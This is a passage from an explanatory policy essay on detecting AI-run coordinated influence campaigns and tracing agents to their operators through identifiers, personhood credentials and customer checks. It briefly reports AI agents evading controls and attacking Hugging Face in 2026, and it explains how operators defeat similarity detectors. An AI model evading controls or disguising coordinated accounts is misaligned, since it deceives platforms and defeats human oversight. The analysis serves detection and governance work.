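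The principle can therefore handle a crowd of harmless agents, provided that the site may count their combined effect. An American court reasoned this way in *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), when a judge stopped a program that made up only about 1.5% of eBay's traffic, partly because others would have followed its example. But the same reasoning could give a dominant platform an excuse to exclude competitors. Lawmakers could require the largest platforms to publish their limits, apply them equally to their own agents and show that the limits are necessary. The volunteers who run the hiking site have no time to write such a justification, so publishing a limit should be enough for them.

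## Can coordinated AI behaviour be detected?

A platform can act against 5,000 accounts run by one operator only if it can tell that they are linked. Software can often detect the link when the accounts copy one another, but it does much worse when an AI model writes something different for each account. It also sometimes flags people who merely agree with each other.

### How detection works

An account in a campaign may look ordinary on its own, so researchers compare accounts with each other. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) describes the aim as uncovering suspiciously similar behaviour, such as identical patterns of reposting. The usual method has four steps:

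1. Record what each account does, including the links it shares, the times it posts and the words it uses.
2. Measure how similar each pair of accounts is.
3. Estimate how similar the accounts would be if independent people ran them.
4. Link the pairs that are far more similar than that, and keep the clusters that chance can't explain.

The estimate for independent users is the hardest part. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) points out that the method assumes genuine users behave somewhat differently from one another. Because many people do the same popular things, researchers give common actions less weight. A standard weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio of all accounts to those that took the action. On a platform with a million accounts, a link that 100,000 of them shared gets a weight of 2.3, while a link that only ten shared gets 11.5.

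Shared timing also has to be compared with what chance would produce. Suppose two people each post ten times a day at random moments. If we divide the day into 720 slots of two minutes, they should post in the same slot about 10 × 10 / 720 = 0.14 times a day, or four times a month. Sixty shared slots in a month would be suspicious. But a million accounts form nearly 500 billion pairs, so a one-in-a-billion coincidence would still occur in about 500 of them. Real people also post at the same time more often than this calculation predicts, because many of them react to the same goal in a match or the same news alert.

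Busy accounts cause another problem, because they have more chances to match. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, a study of the messaging platform Telegram, correct for this by dividing the number of matching posts, c, by a figure based on how much the two channels post, n₁ and n₂:

similarity = c / √(n₁ × n₂)

Two news channels with 2,000 posts each and 60 matches score 0.03, while two small channels with 100 posts each and 12 matches score 0.12. Without this correction for the number of posts, large news channels ranked above the fake ones, because channels covering the same events publish many similar posts.

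Language models weaken this method because they can reword or translate a message with almost no effort. Software that compares meaning can still link the new versions, but a match in meaning is weaker evidence of coordination than a match in wording, because many genuine users may be making the same point.

### Tests on AI-written campaigns

Researchers rarely know which real accounts are coordinated, so they often rely on lists of accounts that platforms have suspended, which leave out any the platforms missed. Antonakaki and Ioannidis avoided this problem by adding invented campaigns to real data. They collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels posted between March and August 2025, about a fifth of them on the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. A language model then wrote posts for groups of 5 to 20 fake channels, mixing ordinary news with a fictional claim, such as a rumour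 about a new humanitarian corridor. The researchers never published these posts on Telegram.

The researchers measured how often a detector gave a randomly chosen campaign channel a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect detector would do this 100% of the time, and one that guessed at random would do it 50% of the time.

| What the detector compares | Easier campaigns | Harder campaigns |
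|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 100% when channels copied each other | 36–53% when each channel used its own words |
| Links | 100% when posts shared a link | No better than chance without one |
| Timing | 95–97% when channels posted together | 42–54% when they posted at different times |
| Similar words | 86–93% when reworded claims included distinctive names | 74–80% when they didn't |
| Similar meaning | 100% when channels pushed the claim often | 87–94% when they pushed it rarely |

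The detector that compared meaning did best by far. It even found campaigns in which half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. It scored 87% on a quiet campaign in which each channel had its own voice. Over three versions of that campaign, however, only about one of the 30 top-ranked channels belonged to it. This makes the detector less useful to moderators than its score suggests, because they have time to check only the top of the list.

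The detector had to flag 16.6% of ordinary channels to catch 80% of the quiet campaign's channels. With ten campaign channels among 195 ordinary ones, that means eight correct flags and about 32 false ones. It could catch 80% of the louder campaigns' channels while flagging at most 0.3% of ordinary ones.

The false flags also fell unevenly across political groups. In the quiet campaign, the detector flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran and 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, but no Israeli ones. During the Iran–Israel war, the detector that compared words flagged more than 60% of the Israeli channels. There were only eight Israeli channels, so their exact rates mean little, but the contrast suggests that a platform can't fix the problem by correcting for one known bias. Channels that relay the same news agencies or echo each other were most at risk of being falsely flagged.

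Real campaigns could be harder to find than these, because the fake channels had only two weeks of history, whereas real operators often use older accounts, which may look more trustworthy. They could also be easier to find, because real operators make mistakes that a researcher's script doesn't, such as logging in to several accounts from one device.

Detectors that judge one account at a time can also be unreliable. La Gatta et al. (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, asked language models to pick out bots in older collections of accounts. In a 2020 collection, the models found 62% of the bots, and 73% of the accounts they flagged were bots. In a 2017 collection, the models classified 81% of accounts correctly but found only 46% of the bots. Overall accuracy was high mainly because most of the accounts were human.

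These collections predate modern AI-written accounts, so newer bots could be harder to find. Antonakaki and Ioannidis cite BotSim, an experiment in which detectors trained on older data lost accuracy against a simulated network of AI-driven bots. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) says many benchmarks overstate how well detectors work because they compare bots with randomly chosen users. A fairer test would include real people who post as often as bots do.

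### When most flags are wrong

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false flags if coordinated accounts are rare. Suppose that 10,000 of a platform's million accounts are coordinated, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It produces 9,000 correct flags and 9,900 false ones. In general, if p is the share of accounts that are coordinated, c the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of genuine accounts that it wrongly flags, then

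share of flags that are correct = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

The table applies this to the same million accounts. The last two rows use the rates for the detector that compared meaning on Telegram, although those rates could be quite different on a larger platform.

| Detector | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| Catches 30%, wrongly flags 1% | 3,000 | 9,900 | 23% |
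| Telegram rates, loud campaigns (80% and 0.3%) | 8,000 | 2,970 | 73% |
| Telegram rates, quiet campaign (80% and 16.6%) | 8,000 | 164,340 | 5% |

If operators get better at disguising their accounts while genuine users behave as before, the catch rate may fall from 90% to 30%. The platform would then miss 7,000 of the 10,000 coordinated accounts instead of 1,000, and would still wrongly flag 9,900 genuine users. For nine in ten flags to be correct at the 90% catch rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of genuine accounts.

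More of a platform's flags will be correct if it searches where coordinated accounts are more common. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 accounts using a particular hashtag before an election are coordinated. The detector, which catches 90% of coordinated accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others, would produce 1,800 correct flags and 80 false ones, so 96% would be correct. The 1% rate is optimistic here, because genuine campaigners who use the same hashtag resemble each other more than strangers do.

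A second test would also help if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Running another detector with the same rates on the 18,900 flagged accounts would leave 8,100 correct flags and 99 false ones. But two tests of similarity will often make the same mistakes. For example, tests of wording, links and timing could all wrongly flag a volunteer who reposts every statement from a charity. A useful second test would use a different kind of evidence, such as a shared device or payment method.

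### Similarity and common control

Genuine users can act alike for many reasons. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) lists viral trends, memes and popular hashtags, which spread through shared emotion or identity without anyone planning them. AI assistants add another reason, since copies of one model often give the same answer. The paper also cites evidence that AI agents can reproduce the patterns of a real influence campaign without direct human control, so apparent coordination may have no organiser.

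A similarity between accounts is stronger evidence of common control if it would rarely occur otherwise. Suppose an investigator starts with a 1% chance that two accounts share an operator, or odds of 1 to 99. If similar comments appear 90% of the time when accounts share an operator and 60% of the time when two strangers use the same AI model, finding them multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the chance to about 1.5%. If a shared payment card appears in 50% of pairs with one operator and 0.1% of other pairs, finding one multiplies the odds by 500 and raises the chance to about 83%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why one payment record can be stronger evidence than hundreds of similar posts.

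People influenced by a campaign are especially easy to mistake for its members. In a second experiment, Antonakaki and Ioannidis simulated Telegram with AI agents playing 100 of the real channels, some of which could see a campaign's posts. In each of two runs with a reworded campaign, 15 ordinary channels began to repeat its claim. The detector that compared meaning wrongly flagged 64 to 66 ordinary channels per run, including 11 that had picked up the claim. No ordinary channel repeated the claim in runs where none of them followed the campaign.

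That detector was barely better than chance in the simulation, although it had found the same kind of campaign perfectly in real data. One reason is that the campaign channels published more ordinary posts, which obscured the campaign posts. A bigger reason is that the agents wrote so much alike that the typical ordinary channel's similarity score was about 40 times higher than in the real data. If more people use AI to write their posts, real platforms could resemble this simulation, which would make campaigns harder to find even if their operators changed nothing.

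A classifier that detects AI writing can help show that AI wrote a post, but not that anyone coordinated it. A simple classifier could tell the simulated posts from real posts by the same channels with a score of 96%. It would also flag a citizen who used an assistant to write one sincere comment.

In their paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues propose looking for signs at three levels:

- **Account.** Researchers can check whether a persona stays consistent, how it interacts with others, whether its style suddenly changes, and how it responds to correction.
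- **Network.** They can look for accounts that divide up tasks, interact repeatedly, change how they frame an issue at the same time, or move together between platforms.
- **System.** They can look for agents that share information, revise their tactics, or reassign tasks after a platform intervenes.

The account signs help identify a fake persona, but a single novelist using a pseudonym could also show some of them. The network signs are better evidence that accounts act together. The system signs come closest to showing how the group works, though outsiders can rarely observe them directly. Schroeder and colleagues treat all these signs as matters of degree, which fits the evidence better than a single test for whether something is a swarm.

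To tell directed coordination from emergent coordination, an investigator usually needs evidence from inside the system.

| Evidence | Directed coordination | Emergent coordination | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Tell the agents to act together | Don't ask them to | Come from unconnected people |
| Messages or shared files | May not be necessary | Link the agents before they act together | Don't link the agents |
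| Division of tasks | Follows the operator's plan | Develops as the agents interact | Arises only by chance |
| Response when accounts disappear | Others take over on instruction | Others take over without instruction | Others continue as before |

Suspending accounts can serve as a rough test of coordination. Suppose 50 accounts promote a candidate, and five of them handle all replies to journalists. If a platform suspends those five and five others take over within an hour, the accounts are probably coordinated. If none do, the accounts may just share similar opinions. But a real campaign team would also replace its press officers, so the test can reveal organisation without showing that the accounts are fake. A lack of visible communication doesn't rule out coordination either, because agents might communicate in ways that an observer doesn't recognise.

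### What each observer can see

No single organisation usually has all the evidence in that table.

| Observer | What it sees | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Accounts, posts and logins on its own service | Agents' instructions and activity elsewhere |
| Model provider | Requests to its model and the answers | What customers do with the answers, and their use of other models |
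| Operator | Its agents' instructions, messages and actions | Other operators' instructions and logs |
| Regulator | Reports from companies and the public, and data it demands | Anything that nobody noticed or reported |

Editors, social networks and AI developers can see very different parts of the same campaign. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes two campaigns that OpenAI exposed in October 2026. In one, Iranian operators invented seven journalists and published nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. An editor at one outlet would have seen only a freelance writer with a polished article. A social network would also have seen little, because the operators' comments there attracted few likes or replies. OpenAI could see one set of accounts using ChatGPT to improve the articles and write pitches to editors.

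The Russian campaign depended much more on people. Its operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local staff, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. These staff, rather than ChatGPT, seem to have produced much of the research the centre published. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of the work.

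In one of those reports, the operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed that one of the events took place. After a Polish news site covered it, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. A detector that compared social media accounts would probably have missed the operation, because it worked through schools and news outlets.

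OpenAI said the two campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Both were closer to AI-assisted content production, the lowest of four levels in Schroeder and colleagues' classification, than to adaptive groups of agents. The Iranian personas also fit the second level, in which people direct a set of synthetic identities. A law that applied only to autonomous swarms would therefore miss both campaigns.

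What a provider sees can also be misleading. The Russian operators took credit for some events they hadn't caused, so OpenAI had to check their reports against what happened. Many requests are ambiguous, since a propagandist and a student may both ask for a translation of the same speech. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) therefore describes looking for patterns of behaviour instead of judging requests one at a time.

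OpenAI can expose only campaigns that use its models, so we can't conclude from these cases that most campaigns still rely on people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese operation with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts that also used AI models running on its own computers, where no outside provider could have seen the requests. A campaign that ran entirely on such models would be missing from OpenAI's reports, however many agents it used.

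An operator can observe its own agents better than anyone else can, though OpenAI was slow to recognise its own in July 2026. Operators who deliberately run a campaign know what their agents are doing and have a strong incentive to hide it.

### What regulators can require

Regulators can still set useful rules when detection is unreliable, as long as those rules allow for mistakes. They could start by requiring stronger evidence for harsher penalties. If h is the harm of acting against a genuine account and b is the benefit of acting against a coordinated one, a platform should act only when the chance that the account is coordinated exceeds

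h / (h + b)

If wrongly suspending someone does nine times as much harm as a correct suspension does good, the platform needs to be 90% sure before it suspends an account. If a mistaken label does half as much harm as a correct one does good, the platform needs to be only 33% sure before it applies one. By this reasoning, a detector whose flags are correct 48% of the time could justify a cautious label or a closer look, but not a suspension. How to weigh these harms and benefits is a political judgement, so a regulator should make platforms publish the thresholds they use.

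Governments shouldn't be able to adjust those thresholds for their own supporters. Schroeder and colleagues point out that before Uganda's 2021 election, Facebook suspended coordinated accounts linked to the government, which then blocked access to Facebook. A body independent of the government should therefore supervise the rules, which should apply equally to pro-government accounts.

People also need a way to challenge a flag, as EU law already gives them for suspensions. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 18,900 flags in the first example would take 3,150 hours of staff time, or about 79 working weeks. Platforms could save time by reviewing clusters instead of single accounts, but a mistake would then affect everyone in the cluster. Platforms also can't fully explain their evidence to every user, because operators would use the explanations to improve their disguise. A reasonable compromise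 is to tell users what kind of evidence led to the flag and show an independent reviewer all of it.

Independent tests would show whether the thresholds work. The best available design adds invented campaigns to copies of real data instead of simulating the whole platform. Testers should report how many fake accounts a detector catches, and how many genuine accounts it flags in each language and political community. They should also repeat the test on newer data and on other platforms, as *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* recommends. Schroeder and colleagues add that people who know the local language should check the results, since software can misread slang or a switch between languages.

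Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many real networks a platform misses, which tests on invented campaigns can't do. Suppose a platform finds 40 networks, outside researchers find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The researchers found 12 of the platform's 40, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all networks, there are about 100 in total, and 42 are on neither list. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The true number would be higher if both teams found mainly the easy cases, so the estimate is best read as a minimum. The method also requires platforms to give researchers enough data for a proper search.

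Companies should also share what they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that influence operations seldom stay on one platform and may use different AI models at different stages. In 2025, OpenAI was able to link one actor's use of its models to activity on Anthropic's because Anthropic had published its findings. A regulator could make this sharing routine, for example by requiring a model provider that finds fake journalists to warn the outlets that published them.

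Sharing data can also spread mistakes. If every platform acts on the same list, one mistaken entry could remove a genuine activist from all of them. Each entry should therefore include supporting evidence and an expiry date, and a successful appeal on one platform should correct the list for the others.

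## Can agents be traced to the people who run them?

Even perfect detection would show only that certain agents act together, but a court or regulator also needs to know who runs them. An *agent identifier* is a checkable label that ties an agent to a model, an operator or both. Companies can already use these labels to keep track of their own agents. The labels are much less useful for tracing agents run by strangers, because an operator with something to hide can leave them off.

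### What an identifier could contain

*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by Alan Chan and colleagues, describes an identifier that contains at least a unique number for one running copy of an agent. The identifier can also include certificates, in which someone vouches for a claim about the agent, and a link to the person or company responsible for the agent. That link doesn't have to be public, just as anyone can note a car's number plate but usually only the authorities can look up the owner.

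| Part | Example | Who could vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name and version | The model provider |
| Running copy | A number for this copy and for the agent that started it | The company whose machines run it |
| Operator | A furniture maker's company registration | A bank, public register or identity-checking company |
| Permissions | May spend up to €5,000 on oak this week | The operator |

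Each copy of an agent needs its own identifier because two copies can have different users, tools and memories. If the identifier also records which agent started the copy, an investigator can follow a harmful task that one agent has split among several others. Internet addresses and login tokens are poor substitutes, since many users can share one address and a token usually works for only one service.

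*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) would add fingerprints of the agent's algorithm and behaviour, which could help reveal that someone had put a different agent behind a valid label. The fingerprints would probably help less in identifying which copy acted, because copies of one model tend to behave alike.

A certificate is reliable only if the issuer properly checks what it certifies. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it, probably because dubious sites had the most to gain from being certified.

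### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a furniture maker sends an agent to buy oak from a merchant it has never dealt with. A purchase with an identifier could work like this:

1. An identity-checking company confirms who the furniture maker is. The agent gets a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. The identity company signs a certificate that links the public key to the furniture maker, and the furniture maker signs a spending limit of €5,000.
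2. The agent sends the merchant its certificate and spending limit along with an offer.
3. The merchant's software replies with a random number, which the agent signs with its private key. The software checks the signature against the public key, so a thief who had copied only the certificate would fail. It also checks that the order is within the limit and that nobody has withdrawn the certificate.
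4. Both sides record the agent's number, its permissions, the order and the time.
5. If the agent misbehaves, the merchant reports its number, and the identity company adds the certificate to a public list of withdrawn ones.

Merchants that don't check the list will accept a withdrawn certificate until it expires. An agent that places one order a minute could place another 1,440 orders with a certificate that lasts a day, but only 15 with one that lasts 15 minutes. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry design, therefore favours short-lived identities tied to an agent's code and model. The identity company must also decide whether to bar one copy of an agent or all of the furniture maker's agents. Barring one copy achieves little if its operator can start another a second later.

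Many people skip these steps and give an agent their own password. The merchant's log then records the order as the owner's, even if the owner knew nothing about it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US standards institute NIST, warns against this habit. It also warns against long-lived access keys that work for anyone who holds them, which people often leave unprotected in files and logs.

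A good log would have helped the baker whose loan the bank refused. A chain of identifiers could have shown which companies' agents had handled the disputed invoice. But finding the lost note would also have required the companies to keep records of what each agent sent and received.

### What companies and standards bodies have adopted

Much of the technology for tracing companies' own agents already exists. The OAuth standard lets someone give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, relies on it. SPIFFE, another standard, gives cryptographic identities to programs inside a company.

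In 2025, OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests to websites so that the sites could recognise them. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that combines software controls with optional hardware monitoring. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) reports that several identity organisations are building ways to verify agents and obtain human approval. They include GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers, and FIDO, which develops login standards. NIST described FIDO's work on linking agents to their users as still at an early stage.

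NIST is also moving slowly. In February 2026, it published a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards could work for agents. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November, the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, but the institute was still asking for feedback. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.)

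The proposed project would at first cover only agents inside companies and leave out "external agents from untrusted sources". This is a sensible place to start because a company can control its own agents, but it postpones the harder problem of strangers' agents on the open web.

*AI Identity* (2026) found that no technical standard covers the whole process by which a person authorises an agent and that agent authorises others. It also found no federal US law on AI identity. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no single system for identifying AI agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

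Registries could also help trace agents, but they differ in what they record. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the EU's AI register lists a system and its provider. If 10,000 businesses use that system, the register can't show whose copy placed a particular order. The paper also describes Kevin Werbach's proposal for tiers of registration modelled on company law, in which the basic tier would give each agent a unique identifier.

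### Five actions and the need for names

The Cooperative AI Foundation's Brookings workshop memo, *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, lists five kinds of action, which depend on identity to different degrees.

| Action | What the memo proposes | Why identity matters |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Standard agent identifiers and model registries | These provide the identity |
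| Evaluate | Tests of how agents behave with other systems | Testers need to know which version they tested, but not who will run it |
| Monitor | Continuous monitoring and automatic containment | A surge is visible without names, but stopping one operator's whole fleet requires linking its agents |
| Report | Ways to report incidents before they spread | A report has to reach someone who can stop the agent |
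| Incentivise | Liability, insurance and procurement standards | A victim needs someone to sue, but a government buying agents already knows its supplier |

Governments could therefore begin with tests and procurement standards while engineers work on identifiers. Liability for harm on the open web will have to wait for those identifiers, unless investigators can find the operator some other way. Rules that apply above a certain number of agents also depend on tracing agents to their operators.

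### Why one party can pose as many

In a *Sybil attack*, a single party poses as many. John Douceur of Microsoft Research proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that, without a trusted authority, computers whose only information about each other comes from messages can't determine how many separate parties they are dealing with, except under conditions that would be unrealistic in a large network.

Two strangers can prove they are separate only by doing something that one of them couldn't do alone. For example, a website could give every visitor a different puzzle with a ten-second limit, which is just enough time for a cheap phone to solve it. Someone with 1,000 times the phone's computing power could solve 1,000 puzzles in that time and pose as 1,000 visitors. Making the puzzle ten times harder would reduce that to 100 visitors, but it would also shut out everyone with a cheap phone.

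The site would also have to test everyone at once. Otherwise, the impostor could solve one puzzle, take a new name and solve the next, building up any number of identities. A real website can't test all its users at the same moment.

Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for it, an impostor with five accepted identities can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. Even an impostor with only a cheap phone can gain several identities if members test newcomers at different times. It can pass the tests of five members under one name, then those of another five under a second name. With 1,000 honest members, it could obtain 200 identities, one from each group of five.

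A trusted authority avoids these problems only if it gives each party just one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that in practice this requires a manual or in-person check, which can be expensive in a large system. The authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

### What a missing label reveals

When identifiers are voluntary, honest operators label their agents, and the only sign of other operators' agents is the missing label. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) compares identifiers to the transponders that broadcast a ship's identity and position. Some ships that carry sanctioned oil switch theirs off. Radar can still detect these ships, but an unlabeled agent may look like a person using a browser.

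Suppose a website has 100,000 visitors a day: 60,000 people, 39,500 agents with honest operators and 500 agents in a covert campaign. If every honest agent carried a label, the campaign's share of unlabeled visitors would rise only from 0.5% to 0.8%, which would hardly help the site find it. The campaign would stand out only if the 60,000 people could also prove that they were people.

Voluntary labels are still useful when nobody intends harm. If a faulty buying agent sends a merchant the same order 50 times, a label helps the merchant quickly find someone to stop it. Labels are less reliable when agents themselves evade controls, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Hugging Face could have relied on a label only if OpenAI's network had attached it to everything the agents sent and the agents had not found a way around that network.

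### Refusing agents without labels

A site could turn away any agent that doesn't identify itself. This works best on connections meant only for programs, such as one they use to place orders. Elsewhere, the site first has to recognise the agent. NIST notes that businesses may struggle to distinguish agents from customers, especially if the customers have shared their passwords. Chan and colleagues suggest tests like CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out, only as a stopgap.

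They also propose *agent channels*, separate entrances for agents that could offer faster service or looser usage limits. These would give honest operators a reason to label their agents. A site could also close the agents' entrance during an attack without shutting out people, though an attacker could still use the entrance meant for people.

The main privacy risk is that if an agent shows the same ID number everywhere, sites could combine their logs to work out what its owner reads and buys. Using a different number for each site would prevent this, but then only the issuer could trace an agent that had harmed several sites.

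A refusal rule could exclude hobbyists whose labels a site doesn't recognise, as well as people the site mistakes for bots. It would also give power to whoever decides which labels count. Cloudflare, for example, handles traffic for roughly a fifth of websites, so its choices about which agents to trust could affect much of the web.

Someone who runs a freely downloadable model at home could still get a label if the issuer checked the operator instead of the model. But the rule would not stop a covert campaign from running the same model without a label and making its agents browse like people.

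### Proving that each user is a person

Chan and colleagues mention *personhood credentials*, which Adler and colleagues proposed in 2024. An issuer checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, then gives them one. The person can use it to prove to a website that they are a distinct human being without revealing who they are. In a well-designed system, the site recognises the same person when they return, but it can't link them to their accounts elsewhere, even with the issuer's help.

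If a site allowed one account per credential, an operator would need credentials from 5,000 people to run 5,000 accounts. This scheme relies on Douceur's trusted authority but adds protection for anonymity. A credential would not prove that the person it was issued to wrote the posts, because that person could sell it or lend it to an agent. At $20 each, 5,000 credentials would cost $100,000, which would deter a small fraudster but not a government.

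The scheme protects people's privacy better when they use websites than when they apply to the issuer, which may have to collect sensitive data to check that nobody applies twice. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, scans people's irises for this purpose. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting such data in Spain for up to three months.

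Using government documents would avoid the scans, but about 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank. A single issuer could also silence a critic by refusing or cancelling a credential. Having several issuers would reduce that danger but weaken the limit. If a site accepted credentials from five issuers that didn't compare their records, 1,000 people could obtain 5,000 credentials.

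Of the three responses, this one does the most against fake crowds run on private machines, because it limits accounts no matter which model writes the posts. It does little against agents that break into systems without opening an account.

### Checking customers of model and computing companies

Model providers and cloud companies could also check who their customers are, as banks do. In 2025, OpenAI began requiring some customers to show a government ID before building products on its most advanced models. Each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, so one person could verify about four a year. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers.

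These checks can link accounts that otherwise seem unrelated. If one customer's agents write for 5,000 accounts on six social networks, the model provider may be the only company that can see the connection. But buying access through a reseller can hide the connection, because the provider then knows only the reseller's name.

Identity checks would greatly reduce privacy because the provider would hold customers' identities alongside everything they ask its agents to do. A leak could expose a journalist's sources or a company's plans. The checks would also exclude people without accepted documents and those in countries the provider doesn't serve. France's competition authority found that three companies hold most of the global market for agents, so a few firms could largely decide who may run a capable agent.

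A model provider's checks don't work for a model that anyone can download, because the provider has no continuing relationship with the user. Checks by cloud companies still work if the operator rents machines, but many campaigns wouldn't need to rent any. If 5,000 accounts each posted four times a day at 70 tokens a post, they would need 1.4 million tokens a day, or about 16 a second. A home computer with a good graphics card can run a mid-sized model at that speed. Reading replies and planning would take more computing power, but the work could still fit on a few private machines. Checks on computing power are more useful against large fleets of agents that reason at length, like the one that attacked Hugging Face, because few people own enough hardware to run them.

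Chan and colleagues suggest that people and agents who encounter locally run agents could report incidents, since no company can monitor those agents directly. Regulators could also require proof of identity when an agent needs someone else's service. A locally run agent still needs an account to post on a social network and a payment method to buy timber. Most social networks could ask only for proof that a distinct person holds the account, while a bank would need the owner's name. An agent that only reads public pages should not have to provide either.
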